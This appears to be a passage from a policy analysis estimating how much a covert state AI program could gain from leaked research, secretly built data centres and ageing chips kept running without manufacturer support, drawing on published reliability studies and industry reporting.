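The author assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and the other half from training compute. A covert program gets the first half through leaked methods and the second through stolen weights. For total research transparency, the sum is

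$$0.5 \times 67\% + 0.5 \times 10\% \approx 38\%$$

One heading in the original table mistakenly labels the 67, 47 and 14 percent as the share of algorithmic progress "defended". The totals work only if these figures are the share leaked, which is also how the team describes them when explaining the three levels. If labs defended 67 percent under total transparency, the first total would be about 22 percent and the last about 43, so publishing everything would leak less than publishing nothing.

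The 38 percent is an average that may never occur, and a government that planned for it would be badly prepared for a successful theft. Stealing only half of a model's weights is of little use, so a theft tends to succeed completely or fail. If the 10 percent is the chance that a program steals a frontier model, the program has a 90 percent chance of getting about 34 percent of the progress and a 10 percent chance of getting about 84 percent.

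The result also assumes that algorithms and compute contribute equally to progress. If regulators got 80 percent of progress to come from compute, the total under full transparency would fall to about 21 percent. If algorithms supplied 80 percent, the covert program could use about 56 percent.

Even 38 percent would leave the covert program far behind if the figure refers to progress measured in powers of ten, as is common in AI forecasting. Forethought calculates that compute grows about a hundredfold in the scenario by 2033. Suppose better algorithms add another hundredfold, which is generous because regulators would be trying to slow algorithmic progress. The open projects would then have improved by a factor of 10,000, or four powers of ten. Leaks alone would improve the covert program by a factor of about 35 under total transparency, 9 under filtered transparency and 2 under algorithmic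 security. Its own research would add to this.

All these figures are rough guesses, and the team says it would welcome forecasts from security experts. The table also has no entry for distillation, so the true totals may be higher. The team still prefers total transparency because it fears bad regulation more than covert programs, and it thinks outside experts can catch regulators' mistakes only if those experts can see the research.

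### What doesn't transfer

The team estimates that a covert program could not use a third of algorithmic progress, even if labs published nearly everything. Part of that third comes from large libraries of practice tasks. Under total transparency, the program could read how a lab uses its tasks but would not get the tasks themselves. It could build its own coding tasks, but replacing tasks written by thousands of specialists would be much harder.

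Other methods work well only on particular hardware. A lab can choose the shape of its network to suit the memory of its chips and the speed of the cables between them. On other chips, the same design may run slowly or not fit at all. Forethought suggests deliberately designing the best software to run very inefficiently on whatever hardware a covert program has. This would probably work better over time, because the open projects would move to new chips while the covert program kept its old ones. But AI systems are already good at improving a measurable score, and speed is easy to measure. A covert program could use them to adapt published methods to its own chips, so this barrier may delay it by months at a time without stopping it.

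Methods that depend on scale are a stronger barrier. Epoch AI points out that some innovations, including the transformer, save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. If a method's benefit doubled with each tenfold increase in the size of a run, a lab with forty times as much compute would get about three times as much benefit as a covert program using the same published method. The program's small stock of chips would then limit how much it gained from such methods as well as the size of its runs.

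Forethought wants the open projects to strongly favour such methods. Regulators could steer projects towards them through the research they approve, but they can't choose what researchers discover.

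## The quality of data centres built in secret

A covert program could copy a frontier lab's methods perfectly and still get less from each chip, because its data centres would probably be worse. In the formula for the size of a training run, the quality of a data centre shows mainly in $u$, the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. A simplified version splits that fraction into parts:

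$$u = k \times r \times (1 - w)$$

Here $k$ is the fraction of its peak that a healthy chip reaches when it has all the data it needs, $r$ is the speed of the slowest chip in the run as a fraction of a healthy chip's speed, and $w$ is the share of time that chips spend waiting for data from each other. $k$ depends mostly on software, while the building and the hardware have more influence on $r$ and $w$.

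Some made-up values show how moderate faults add up. Suppose $k$ is 50 percent. In a good data centre, the slowest chip might run at 98 percent of full speed and the chips might wait 15 percent of the time, which makes $u$ about 42 percent. If the slowest chip runs at 90 percent and the chips wait 35 percent of the time, $u$ falls to 29 percent, so the same chips do 30 percent less training.

One slow chip delays all the others at every step, so slow chips affect large runs most. If one chip in 10,000 is running slowly at any moment, a run on eight chips will hardly ever include a slow one, but a run on 50,000 chips has a 99 percent chance of including at least one.

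### Power and cooling

Experienced builders plan a data centre well before its chips go on sale. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips at a 150-megawatt site. Meta's engineers had to choose the number of chips and start on the network and cooling 6 to 12 months early, with only limited data from the manufacturer. They projected that running each chip at 1,000 watts instead of 1,200 would slow it by 5 percent, but that using the saved power to run extra chips would raise the site's total output by 9 percent. A covert program with a fixed stock of chips would benefit from lowering the wattage only if it was short of power.

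After installation, the engineers found that the sensors in the racks' power supplies consistently read too high, so they compared them with an oscilloscope and with sensors further up the line. With the corrected readings, they could safely raise the power limit on each chip from 960 to 1,020 watts, which made training 2 to 3 percent faster. They also found that 5 to 10 percent of the power was unusable because the equipment was placed unevenly. The fullest switchboards set the limit for all of them, even though some had plenty of capacity to spare. The engineers left the racks of AI chips where they were because moving them would have meant re-laying a great deal of optical fibre.

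Training also puts an unusual strain on the power supply. When chips pause to exchange results, an H100's power draw falls by 80 percent within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026), and then jumps back up. In a large run, tens of thousands of chips do this in unison. According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), such swings wear out transformers and power electronics and can make rotating machinery vibrate. Meta gave its chips dummy calculations to run during the pauses, which use up to 800 watts per chip but slow training by less than 3 percent. A covert program could copy this fix from the published account if its engineers recognised the problem before it damaged equipment.

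Uneven cooling slows chips. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (Go, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied three small clusters of 32 or 64 chips. In the Nvidia servers, fans blow air from front to back, so the chips at the back receive air already warmed by those in front. The rear chips ran up to 27 percent hotter and automatically slowed down to avoid damage. Giving the cooler chips more work improved efficiency by 4 percent for one model, but reduced it by 7 percent for another whose layers couldn't be divided as evenly. *Lit Silicon* (2025) improved performance by up to 6 percent on AMD chips with about 200 lines of code.

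These losses are modest, and software can undo part of them. A fault is much worse. During the study by Go and colleagues, a power failure in one server made its chips run more than four times slower, which disrupted the whole run. An inexperienced operator might take longer to find the faulty server. Heat also shortens the life of chips, which matters more to a program that can't replace them.

### Slow links and unlike chips

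A poor network can waste far more than poor cooling. Go and colleagues simulated the training of a model the size of GPT-3 on up to 8,000 chips. With links of 100 gigabits a second between servers, the speed-up from adding chips was up to 9.7 times smaller than the ideal. Links of 800 gigabits a second improved the speed-up by up to 4.2 times. These are the worst cases, and the simulation spread a job of fixed size over more and more chips, which makes the delay from communication look especially large. A larger model or more data per step would give each chip more to do between exchanges. Still, a program that saved money on cables could lose half its computing power even if all its chips worked.

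Frontier labs spend heavily to avoid this. Meta connected its 83,000 chips through three layers of switches, at 800 gigabits a second for each chip, twice the speed in Nvidia's reference design. The switches alone use 8 to 9 percent of the site's power.

The chips inside a server also need fast links, whose speed is limited by the manufacturer's technology. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's own links are more than ten times faster than the standard ones used with Huawei's Ascend 910C. Huawei has since developed its own faster system, the Unified Bus, so the gap may be smaller for newer Chinese chips.

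Mixing different chips in one run creates further waste. If half the chips work at full speed, the other half work at 50 percent and all get the same amount of work, the fast ones spend half their time waiting, and the run loses a third of the chips' combined speed. Engineers could in principle avoid this by giving the slow chips less work, but the chips may also differ in memory, in the number formats they handle well and in the software they need. Go and colleagues found that 32 of Nvidia's H200s, which have more memory, could outperform 64 H100s when the job needed a lot of communication, but only after careful tuning. A mixed cluster would need such tuning for every combination of chips.

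Even chips with the same name can differ. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes many versions of Huawei's Ascend 950, with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. Only some of the parts meet the full specification, so Huawei pairs weaker processors with weaker memory and sells them as separate versions.

A covert program with different types of chip would sensibly keep them apart. It could use its largest matching set for its main training run, and the rest for experiments or for generating attempts at tasks in post-training. This would waste little computing power, but its largest run would be smaller than one would estimate from its total chip count.

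### Why secrecy makes building harder

The best data centre for training is very large, full of identical new chips and built by people who have done it before. Secrecy makes all of this harder. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that smaller facilities are harder to tell from ordinary buildings, which gives a state that breaks an agreement a reason to avoid big ones.

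Meta estimates that a 150-megawatt site could hold 108,000 H100s, or fewer GB200s that together do 1.9 times as much training. At that rate, the 500,000 H100e in the scenario's covert program would need about 700 megawatts with H100s, or about 370 megawatts with GB200s. Even with GB200s, a single site would need well over twice the power of Meta's data centre. Splitting the program across many sites would require many sets of plans, cooling equipment and tests, and a scarce group of experts would have to look after all of them.

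A secret buyer also has less choice. It may have to accept whatever chips it can get, including old ones and small batches of different models. It can't openly invite the most experienced builders to bid, and it has to consider their discretion as well as their skill. A contractor who is excellent at building military bunkers or ordinary server halls may never have tested a network for 50,000 chips. And a buyer that the manufacturer doesn't know about gets no early data on the next chip, so it can't start planning for that chip until other buyers have finished.

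### One run in several places

Splitting the chips between distant sites would do little harm to experiments, or to the part of post-training in which copies of a model attempt tasks independently. It would cause problems when several sites have to train one model together.

In ordinary training, the chips combine their corrections to the model after every step. If they work for $c$ seconds on each step and exchange $D$ bytes every $H$ steps over a link that carries $B$ bytes a second, the share of time they spend waiting is

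$$w = \frac{D/B}{Hc + D/B}$$

For a model with a trillion parameters, the sites must send about 2 trillion bytes of corrections in each exchange, which takes 160 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits a second. If a training step takes 20 seconds and the sites exchange corrections after every step, they spend 89 percent of the time waiting. Exchanging corrections only once every 500 steps reduces that to less than 2 percent.

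Low-communication training lets groups of chips train a model together while exchanging little data. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each group trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. With eight groups, the model was as good as one trained the ordinary way, with 500 times less communication. The models were tiny, with at most 400 million parameters. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train a model with 10 billion parameters on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The chips were busy 83 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent when all of them were in the United States.

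This avoids most of the delay from slow links, at least for a model of that size. But Kimi K3 has 280 times as many parameters as Prime Intellect's model. The copies also drift apart while they train separately, which can make the combined model worse, and each site needs a fast internal network and enough chips to hold and train a full copy. A covert program could therefore split a run without losing most of its compute, but it would have to solve some problems that a lab with a single large site doesn't have. Any lab that trains across several data centres will work on the same problems, and may publish its solutions.

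### China's idle data centres

China's construction boom shows that a country can build AI data centres quickly and still get little use from them. Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*, an opinion article, counts more than 500 projects announced between late 2023 and early 2024. A notable share of the new centres then stood unused, and China's main planning agency set a target of getting at least 60 percent of the country's data centres online by the end of the year.

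The article mainly blames a lack of customers, but a covert program wouldn't need any. Of 144 companies that registered to develop language models in 2024, only about 10 percent were still investing in large-scale training, because most had decided to adapt existing models such as DeepSeek's.

Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling*, citing Chinese media, says that operators overestimated demand and also lacked the skills for complex AI work, which is the more relevant reason here. Neither article measures how fast the chips ran or how many centres were badly built, so nobody can estimate $u$ from the idle buildings.

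Still, the shortage of customers can't be the full explanation. TrendForce's *DeepSeek R2 Model Launch Reportedly Delayed Amid Huawei Ascend Chip Hurdles* (2025) cites a Chinese outlet's report that a severe shortage of high-end chips was slowing DeepSeek's training. One of China's best labs was apparently short of computing power while other data centres had too much. Some of that spare capacity was probably of the wrong type, in the wrong place or in pieces too small for training. A government could order chips to be reassigned, but reassigning them wouldn't turn a scattered collection into a good cluster.

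### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

Even skilled developers can struggle to switch chips, as DeepSeek did. After the success of R1 in January 2025, the Chinese authorities encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. Olcott and Wu (2025), in *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips*, report that DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems while training its next model, R2. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but they still couldn't complete a successful training run together. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model.

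Industry insiders told Olcott and Wu that the Chinese chips were less stable, had slower links and came with inferior software. One source said the failed training was the main reason R2 missed its planned May launch. Another said that preparing the data had also taken longer than expected, and the outlet cited by TrendForce blamed poor data as well as scarce chips. Olcott and Wu's sources are unnamed, and neither company commented, so it is hard to say how much of the delay was Huawei's fault. But DeepSeek had an experienced team, help from the manufacturer's engineers and no need to hide, and it still couldn't train its model on unfamiliar chips in time.

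The problem has since become smaller. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) describes how the team adjusted all the model's parameters on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) noted at the time that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling to train a model from the start, which is harder than post-training. By October, Shan and Patel considered Huawei's software mature and expected DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028.

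DeepSeek now plans to train its V5 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, calls this a crucial test for a Chinese alternative to Nvidia. If the training succeeds, a leading lab and a leading manufacturer, cooperating openly, will have needed about two years to make the switch.

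A Chinese program that started in 2029 would benefit from that work. DeepSeek has already published much of its software for Ascend chips, and a domestic manufacturer could help a secret customer in ways that Nvidia couldn't. A state without its own chip industry would have no manufacturer to turn to for such help. The failure in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how well Huawei's chips will work in 2029, but it does show the risk of changing chips in the middle of a program.

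### What a determined state could still do

Governments can build fast and well when they give a project priority, even in secret. During the Second World War, the US government hired DuPont, a large chemical company, to build the Manhattan Project's plutonium reactors at Hanford. This gave the project experienced builders, and most of the workers didn't know what the reactors were for. But the government didn't have to hide the site from satellites or from inspectors with the right to visit.

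Epoch AI notes that xAI built its Colossus cluster, which began with about 100,000 chips, in just over four months, when 16 months would usually be considered very impressive. xAI built it publicly, with help from Nvidia and other suppliers that were happy to advertise their involvement. A state could match xAI's spending and urgency, but to keep the project secret it would have to do without some of those suppliers or tell them about the project and rely on their silence.

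Power supply would probably not delay an openly backed national project either. Epoch AI calculates that the project's 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. American companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use emergency powers to direct that capacity to the project. Large power stations have historically taken about five years to build, so the plan relies on power projects already under way.

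This calculation may be too optimistic. It includes a utilisation factor of 40 percent, the same figure Epoch AI uses for the share of peak speed that the chips reach. But a chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed can draw most of its full power, because moving data also takes energy. Without the factor, the project would need about 18.5 gigawatts, more than twice the planned gas capacity. Scaled down to 500,000 H100e, the calculation gives about 140 megawatts with the factor and 340 without it. The higher figure is close to the 370 megawatts implied by Meta's figures for GB200s.

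Any of these amounts would be small for China, since a few hundred megawatts is the output of one ordinary power station. Rui Ma, who founded the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI industry and told Fortune (2025) that nobody there doubted China could generate enough power for data centres, though Ma isn't an energy expert. A covert program would therefore have less trouble generating the electricity than delivering it in large amounts to places that are supposed to use little.

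A state building data centres in secret would still have money, priority and the power to order domestic companies to cooperate. It may also keep more construction skill than it first appears, since China's boom must have left many contractors with experience of building at least one AI data centre. It would lose the ability to build a single huge site, choose chips and partners freely, and ask any expert in the world why a cluster is slow.

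Epoch AI adds that money can't speed up everything. A much larger training run needs a series of smaller test runs first, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and far more human effort than expected. A patient covert program could accept such delays. If poor contractors delayed it by 18 months, it would lose a tenth of its fifteen years in the scenario, whereas a 30 percent lower $u$ would reduce its computing by 30 percent for as long as the problem lasted. Its staff could gradually fix bad settings and slow software, perhaps with AI doing much of the work. Small sites, weak cabling and misplaced racks would be much harder to correct, as even Meta found.

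## Aging chips without the manufacturer's service

Chips eventually break, even in a good building. A frontier lab can return a broken chip to the manufacturer for a replacement, but a covert program has to repair it or do without. If most AI chips broke after about five years, as one critic of Plan A believes, few would last the fifteen years that the program needs. Data centre records suggest that well-cooled chips usually last longer than five years, although nobody has run a large number of modern AI chips for ten.

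### How chips fail

An H100 is a circuit board that holds a processor, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the parts that regulate their power. A typical server holds eight of these boards, plus its own power supplies, cables and fans or pumps. A fault in any of these parts can stop a chip from working.

A chip's memory sometimes returns a wrong bit. The chip can correct a single wrong bit, but two in the same piece of data can stop the job. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* that Nvidia's recent chips then replace the faulty row of memory with a spare. An A100 can do this for up to 512 rows, but each bank of memory has its own limited supply of spares. Once a bank runs out, its next bad row can disable the chip, which the operator may then have to replace.

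Repeated heating and cooling can crack a chip's solder joints, because its materials expand by different amounts as they warm. The joints inside the memory stacks are especially fine, spaced 10 to 30 thousandths of a millimetre apart, according to Project TBD Vault's *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted*. The same temperature changes can loosen the connection between the chip and the rest of the server, so that the server no longer detects the chip. A technician can sometimes fix this by removing the board and plugging it back in.

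The parts that regulate power also run hot and carry large currents, and the failure of one cheap component can disable an expensive chip. Cooling faults do less damage at first, because an overheated chip slows itself down. Modal, which rents chips from several cloud providers, found that some H100s at one provider reached 94°C and ran at about half speed (Belotti and Chang, 2025, *Keeping 20,000 GPUs healthy*). It also found that chips begin to lose speed in the mid-70s. A program that tolerated such temperatures for years would lose computing power from the start, and more of its chips would eventually fail.

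Some faulty chips keep running but give wrong answers without reporting an error. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes that Google, Meta and Alibaba have all reported this problem in their data centres. These chips are hard to find, and an operator that can't get replacements has a reason to keep using chips it suspects are faulty.

### Failure at different ages

Engineers often describe failures over a product's life with a bathtub curve. The failure rate is high at first, as badly made parts give out, then stays low for some years and rises again as the good parts wear out. A common formula for the share of chips still working after $t$ years is

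$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\eta)^{\beta}}$$

where $\eta$ sets how long the chips last and $\beta$ sets how the failure rate changes with age. The rate falls with age if $\beta$ is below 1, stays constant if it equals 1 and rises if it is above 1. A full bathtub combines all three.

A few years of failure data can't show how many chips will last fifteen years. If 5 percent fail in the first three years and the failure rate stays constant, 77 percent will still work after fifteen. If the failure rate instead rises with age, following a Weibull distribution with shape parameter $\beta = 3$, the same early losses would leave only about 0.2 percent working.

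Real equipment doesn't always have a long middle period of low, stable failure rates. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) reviews earlier research on disk drives, including a study of about 100,000 drives whose replacement rates rose steadily with age. In a Google fleet, the share of drives that failed rose from 1.7 percent in the first year to more than 8.6 percent in the third. Disks have moving parts, so these figures aren't forecasts for chips, but they are a reason not to assume that a low failure rate will last.

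### What the manufacturer supplies

A new cluster needs vendor service before it does any useful work. TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on space data centers, the TSMC bottleneck returning in 2027* (2026) summarises an interview in which Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said that 10 to 15 percent of new chips fail in their first two weeks. Some only need reseating, and others go back to the manufacturer. He said the figure for the H100's generation had since fallen to about 5 percent. At these rates, a program starting with 500,000 untested chips would have to repair or write off between 25,000 and 75,000 of them within weeks. Chips taken from working data centres would mostly have passed this stage.

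The manufacturer's warranty covers defects, usually for three years. The manufacturer also supplies spare parts and new versions of the software that controls the chips. Modal keeps its machines on Nvidia's latest driver and automatically tests each new version of its own system software, because updates tested by hand used to contain many mistakes. A covert program could probably get the same drivers, but it couldn't ask Nvidia to fix a bug that only its own machines had.

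Engineering help matters most when something is wrong with the design. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee needed a lot of help with Titan, a supercomputer that ran on Nvidia chips from 2012 to 2019. Titan had to complete 95 percent of the jobs in a 14-day trial to pass its final tests, but it completed only 92 to 93 percent because of bad solder, according to HotHardware's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification*. Buddy Bland, who ran the project, later told The Next Platform's *Lessons Learned on the World's Largest GPU Supercomputer* that the chips hadn't run well "out of the box" but ran very well after Nvidia and Cray, the machine's builder, had worked on them.

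A manufacturer can also compare faults across all its customers. If a batch of boards has a weak part, the manufacturer can warn other customers before their boards fail. A covert program would see only its own failures and might take months to recognise the pattern.

A domestic manufacturer could provide some of this service, but more people would then know about the program, and the manufacturer's output of chips and parts might be subject to inspection.

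### The repair trade in China

China already has a large stock of advanced Nvidia chips that the United States has barred from export to the country. Nvidia can't legally repair or replace them, and private workshops have taken over the job. The best account, a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg as *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), counts around a dozen such companies, which mostly repair H100s and A100s.

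One repair company in Shenzhen had fixed gaming chips for 15 years before it started on AI chips in late 2024. By July 2025 it was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month. It tests repaired chips in a room that holds 256 servers, under conditions like those in a customer's data centre. It charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip, depending on the fault. Another company repairs up to 200 a month and charges about 10 percent of the chip's original price. The workshops test software, repair fans, find and fix faults in circuit boards and memory, and replace broken parts.

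The workshops' customers evidently find it economical to use restricted chips without approved support, although Nvidia told Reuters that doing so was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Reuters gives no success rate for the repairs, so it is unclear how many chips the workshops cannot fix. Fans and power parts are fairly easy to replace, but replacing a memory stack takes far more specialised equipment, and a damaged processor is probably beyond repair.

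These volumes suggest that a state could do its own repairs. If between 3 and 15 percent of 500,000 chips failed each year, the program would need to repair 15,000 to 75,000 annually. The two companies together can repair about 8,400 a year. If all dozen companies had the capacity of the larger one, they could repair 72,000. At $2,800 each, even 75,000 repairs would cost only $210 million a year. The program would have to train its own technicians or recruit some from the repair trade, but repair skills are much more common than the ability to train a frontier model.

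Parts could be harder to find than technicians. According to Kandek's (2026) notes on another interview, Patel expects memory to be scarce for several years. Manufacturers invested too little in new factories during the last slump, and a factory takes about two years to build. Roughly a third of the big technology companies' capital spending now goes on memory. A workshop that needs HBM has to compete with these companies for new supply or salvage it from dead chips.

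The shortage may be over by 2029, when the covert program in Plan A's scenario would start to need spares in large numbers. The move to new generations of memory would be a longer-lasting problem. By the mid-2030s, memory makers may no longer make the type that fits a chip from 2028. The program could stockpile spares, but it would have to guess which parts would fail.

### Seven years of Titan

Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge, provides the best public record of how long a large number of similar chips last. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov et al., 2020) analyses more than 100,000 chip-years of service from the machine's 18,688 GPU slots. Titan needed three rounds of rework, two on the mechanical assembly of the chips and one on their circuit boards. It used more than 30,000 chips over its life, so Oak Ridge installed more than 11,000 beyond the first 18,688.

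*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers the 19,319 chips that went into service before 2016. Of these, 3,093 failed with a memory error and 1,127 lost their connection to the server. The other 78 percent had neither failure on record when they left service or the study ended. Dividing the 4,220 failures by 100,000 chip-years gives a rate of about 4 percent a year. The true rate for these chips was somewhat higher, because the 100,000 chip-years include newer chips that hardly ever failed.

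Lost connections peaked at about three and a half years, as did one of two waves of memory errors, so the failures didn't follow a bathtub curve. Many of the failures came from a manufacturing defect. The boards had resistors without protection against sulphur, and silver sulphide slowly formed on them until the circuit broke. These failures began in late 2015, peaked in 2016 and ended in early 2017. The damage was permanent, so operators had to replace the chip. A covert program with the same boards could have lost thousands of chips within about a year, unless its technicians identified the faulty resistors and replaced them by hand.

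A large training run works best on identical chips, but identical chips share their defects. A program that bought all its chips from one batch would have a more efficient cluster but be more likely to lose much of it at once.

Heat also made a big difference. Each of Titan's cabinets had three stacked cages of chips, and cold air came in at the bottom. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads the survival curves as showing that more than 95 percent of chips in the bottom cage, where cooling was best, lasted three years. At six years, survival there was above 90 percent in the best positions and above 60 percent in the worst. A constant loss of 1.7 percent a year would leave 90 percent after six years, and a loss of about 8 percent a year would leave 60. Chips in the top cage did worse still, and a reanalysis by Min, Wang and Chen (2026), *SSH-Net*, confirms that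 they had the highest risk of both kinds of failure.

Titan's chips had fewer ways to fail than an H100 because they drew about a third of the power and had no HBM. But the resistor defect raised their failure rate, and a different model might not have a similar defect.

### Evidence from newer chips

Cui and colleagues studied Delta, a system at the University of Illinois, from January 2022 to May 2024. Its 848 older chips, a mixture of A100s and less powerful A40s, logged over 63,000 errors. The chips were much more reliable than this total suggests. One faulty chip produced 99 percent of the most common type of error, at one point for 17 days in a row, and most of the other errors needed only a reset or a server restart.

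Serious memory faults affected at most ten of the 848 chips, or just over 1 percent, in more than two years. Six had uncorrectable two-bit errors, and four failed to replace a bad row of memory. Most of these faults appeared during initial testing, and staff probably replaced the chips. Cui and colleagues counted errors rather than dead chips, and other parts can fail too, so this isn't the full rate of permanent loss. The A100s were also busy only about half the time, much less than in a training cluster.

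A later version of the Delta study found that H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often per chip as A100s. Most of the difference is due to the H100's larger memory, since the rate per gigabyte was only about a third higher.

Operators need spare chips even when few fail permanently. Cui and colleagues project from Delta's record that a larger system would need 5 to 20 percent more chips than its jobs use, to cover for those waiting for a reset or repair. A program with 500,000 chips would have to keep roughly 25,000 to 80,000 of them out of the main run, though it could use some of those for small experiments.

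The only evidence for longer lifetimes comes from company statements and anecdotes. Goedecke reports that Google has claimed to have eight-year-old AI chips in full use, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. An anonymous user on the forum Hacker News described an academic cluster that had lost less than 20 percent of its chips in six years, or less than 4 percent a year. These claims all suggest long lifetimes, but companies tend to boast about their oldest working machines. A server can also stay in use for years because the manufacturer has replaced some of its chips.

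### The dispute over depreciation

A much shorter estimate, of one to three years, has spread widely. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, says technical analyses have converged on this range. The post cites an unnamed Google architect who said that chips in typical AI use last one or two years, or three at most. Goedecke traced the quotation to an anonymous investor's social media post. The architect's remark seems to come from a service that pays industry insiders to answer investors' questions, and Goedecke suspects that such interviews reward people for sounding certain. The architect may be right, but a single unsupported remark is poor evidence against the Titan data.

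The estimate got so much attention because investors were arguing about depreciation, the way a company spreads the cost of equipment over the years it expects to use it. A company that pays $30,000 for a chip and expects to use it for six years records a cost of $5,000 a year. If it expects three years, it records $10,000 a year and reports lower profits. AFP's *AI's $400 bn problem* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the investor Michael Burry called the longer estimates "fraud". Burry thinks the chips are useful for two to three years, while Nvidia says its customers assume four to six.

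The three largest cloud companies all depreciate GPUs over six years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation*. The article predicts that they will move to about five years as Nvidia releases new chips more often, and that companies will keep older training chips busy with less demanding work. An analyst quoted by Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips*, similarly argued that old chips remain useful and don't lose value so fast.

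This argument is mostly about money, and a chip can lose its economic value long before it breaks. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre with limited power earns more by using that power for newer chips. According to figures Goedecke cites, Nvidia's B100 draws twice as much power as an A100 but does five times as much work, so an owner short of electricity would get two and a half times as much work from the same power by switching. Oak Ridge shut Titan down for this reason while it still worked.

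Prices in 2026 didn't match the gloomier forecasts. In a March interview, Patel argued that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier, and in April SemiAnalysis launched an index of H100 rental prices during what it called a great shortage of AI chips. High prices show strong demand and don't prove that the chips are in good condition, but customers would be unlikely to pay them for chips that were about to fail.

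The economic side of the dispute matters little to a covert program. It can't replace its old chips with better ones, so it will run them for as long as they do useful work and it can power them. A company might scrap a four-year-old chip that a covert program would want to keep for another ten years.

### How many chips would be left

If a stock of $N_0$ chips loses a share $a$ each year, the number left after $t$ years is

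$$N_t = N_0(1-a)^t$$

The table applies this to 500,000 chips at three assumed rates. The last column gives the average number of working chips over the scenario's fifteen-year covert program, which determines the program's total computing.

| Attrition per year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years | Average over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 429,000 | 369,000 | 317,000 | 401,000 |
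| 9% | 312,000 | 195,000 | 122,000 | 268,000 |
| 15% | 222,000 | 98,000 | 44,000 | 187,000 |

Most chips would break within five years only if attrition averaged at least 13 percent a year. Very little evidence supports a rate that high. Chinese industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia chip generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance. That fits the five-year claim if nobody repairs the chips, but the same sources described a busy repair trade.

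The Tom's Hardware article *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* extrapolated the 9 percent rate from 54 days of faults during Meta's training of Llama 3. Those faults interrupted training, but many of the chips presumably worked again after a reset, so 9 percent is probably too high an estimate of permanent losses in a well-run cluster. But it is similar to the loss in the worst positions of Titan's bottom cage, so it is a reasonable guess for chips with poor cooling and no repairs.

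For the first five or six years, the evidence favours a failure rate closer to 3 percent than 9, if the program keeps its chips cool and avoids a serious defect. After that, even the table's 3 percent figures may be too optimistic, because they assume that old chips fail no more often than new ones. The five-year claim is probably wrong as a general rule, but a program that has to last until 2044 needs its chips to work for three times that long.

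### Making the stock last

If 9 percent of chips fail each year and technicians repair half of them, the program loses 4.5 percent a year and has about 315,000 chips left after ten years, compared with 195,000 without repairs. These figures assume that a repaired chip is as good as any other, which may not be true of one that has spent years at high temperatures.

Technicians would also have to strip dead servers for parts. Failures are scattered, so a stock can have plenty of working chips but very few complete servers. At 9 percent attrition, if chips fail independently, each has a 62 percent chance of lasting five years. The chance that all eight chips in a server last that long is

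$$0.62^8 \approx 0.02$$

Only about 1,400 of the program's 62,500 servers would still have all eight chips working. Technicians could move the 312,000 surviving chips into 39,000 full servers and use the other 23,500 for spare fans, power supplies and cables. Each move takes labour and risks damage, but otherwise the largest training runs would have to use many incomplete servers.

The program could also match jobs to the condition of its chips. *GPU age-aware scheduling to improve the reliability of leadership jobs on titan* (2018) describes a method, developed at Oak Ridge, that takes account of age when assigning chips to the Titan supercomputer's largest jobs. A covert program could reserve its most reliable chips for the main training run, because one failure there holds up thousands of other chips, while a failure in a small experiment wastes only a few hours on one server.

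The program could also run its chips more gently, which Tom's Hardware suggests would make them last longer. The cut in power that Meta's engineers considered would slow each chip by only 5 percent. Nobody has published how much longer a chip lasts at the lower setting. But if the cut reduced attrition from 9 to 6 percent a year, the program would do about 16 percent more computing over fifteen years, despite the slower chips, and only about 2 percent more over five years. Frontier labs have less reason to make this trade, because they need results sooner and expect to replace the chips anyway.

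### Newer chips elsewhere

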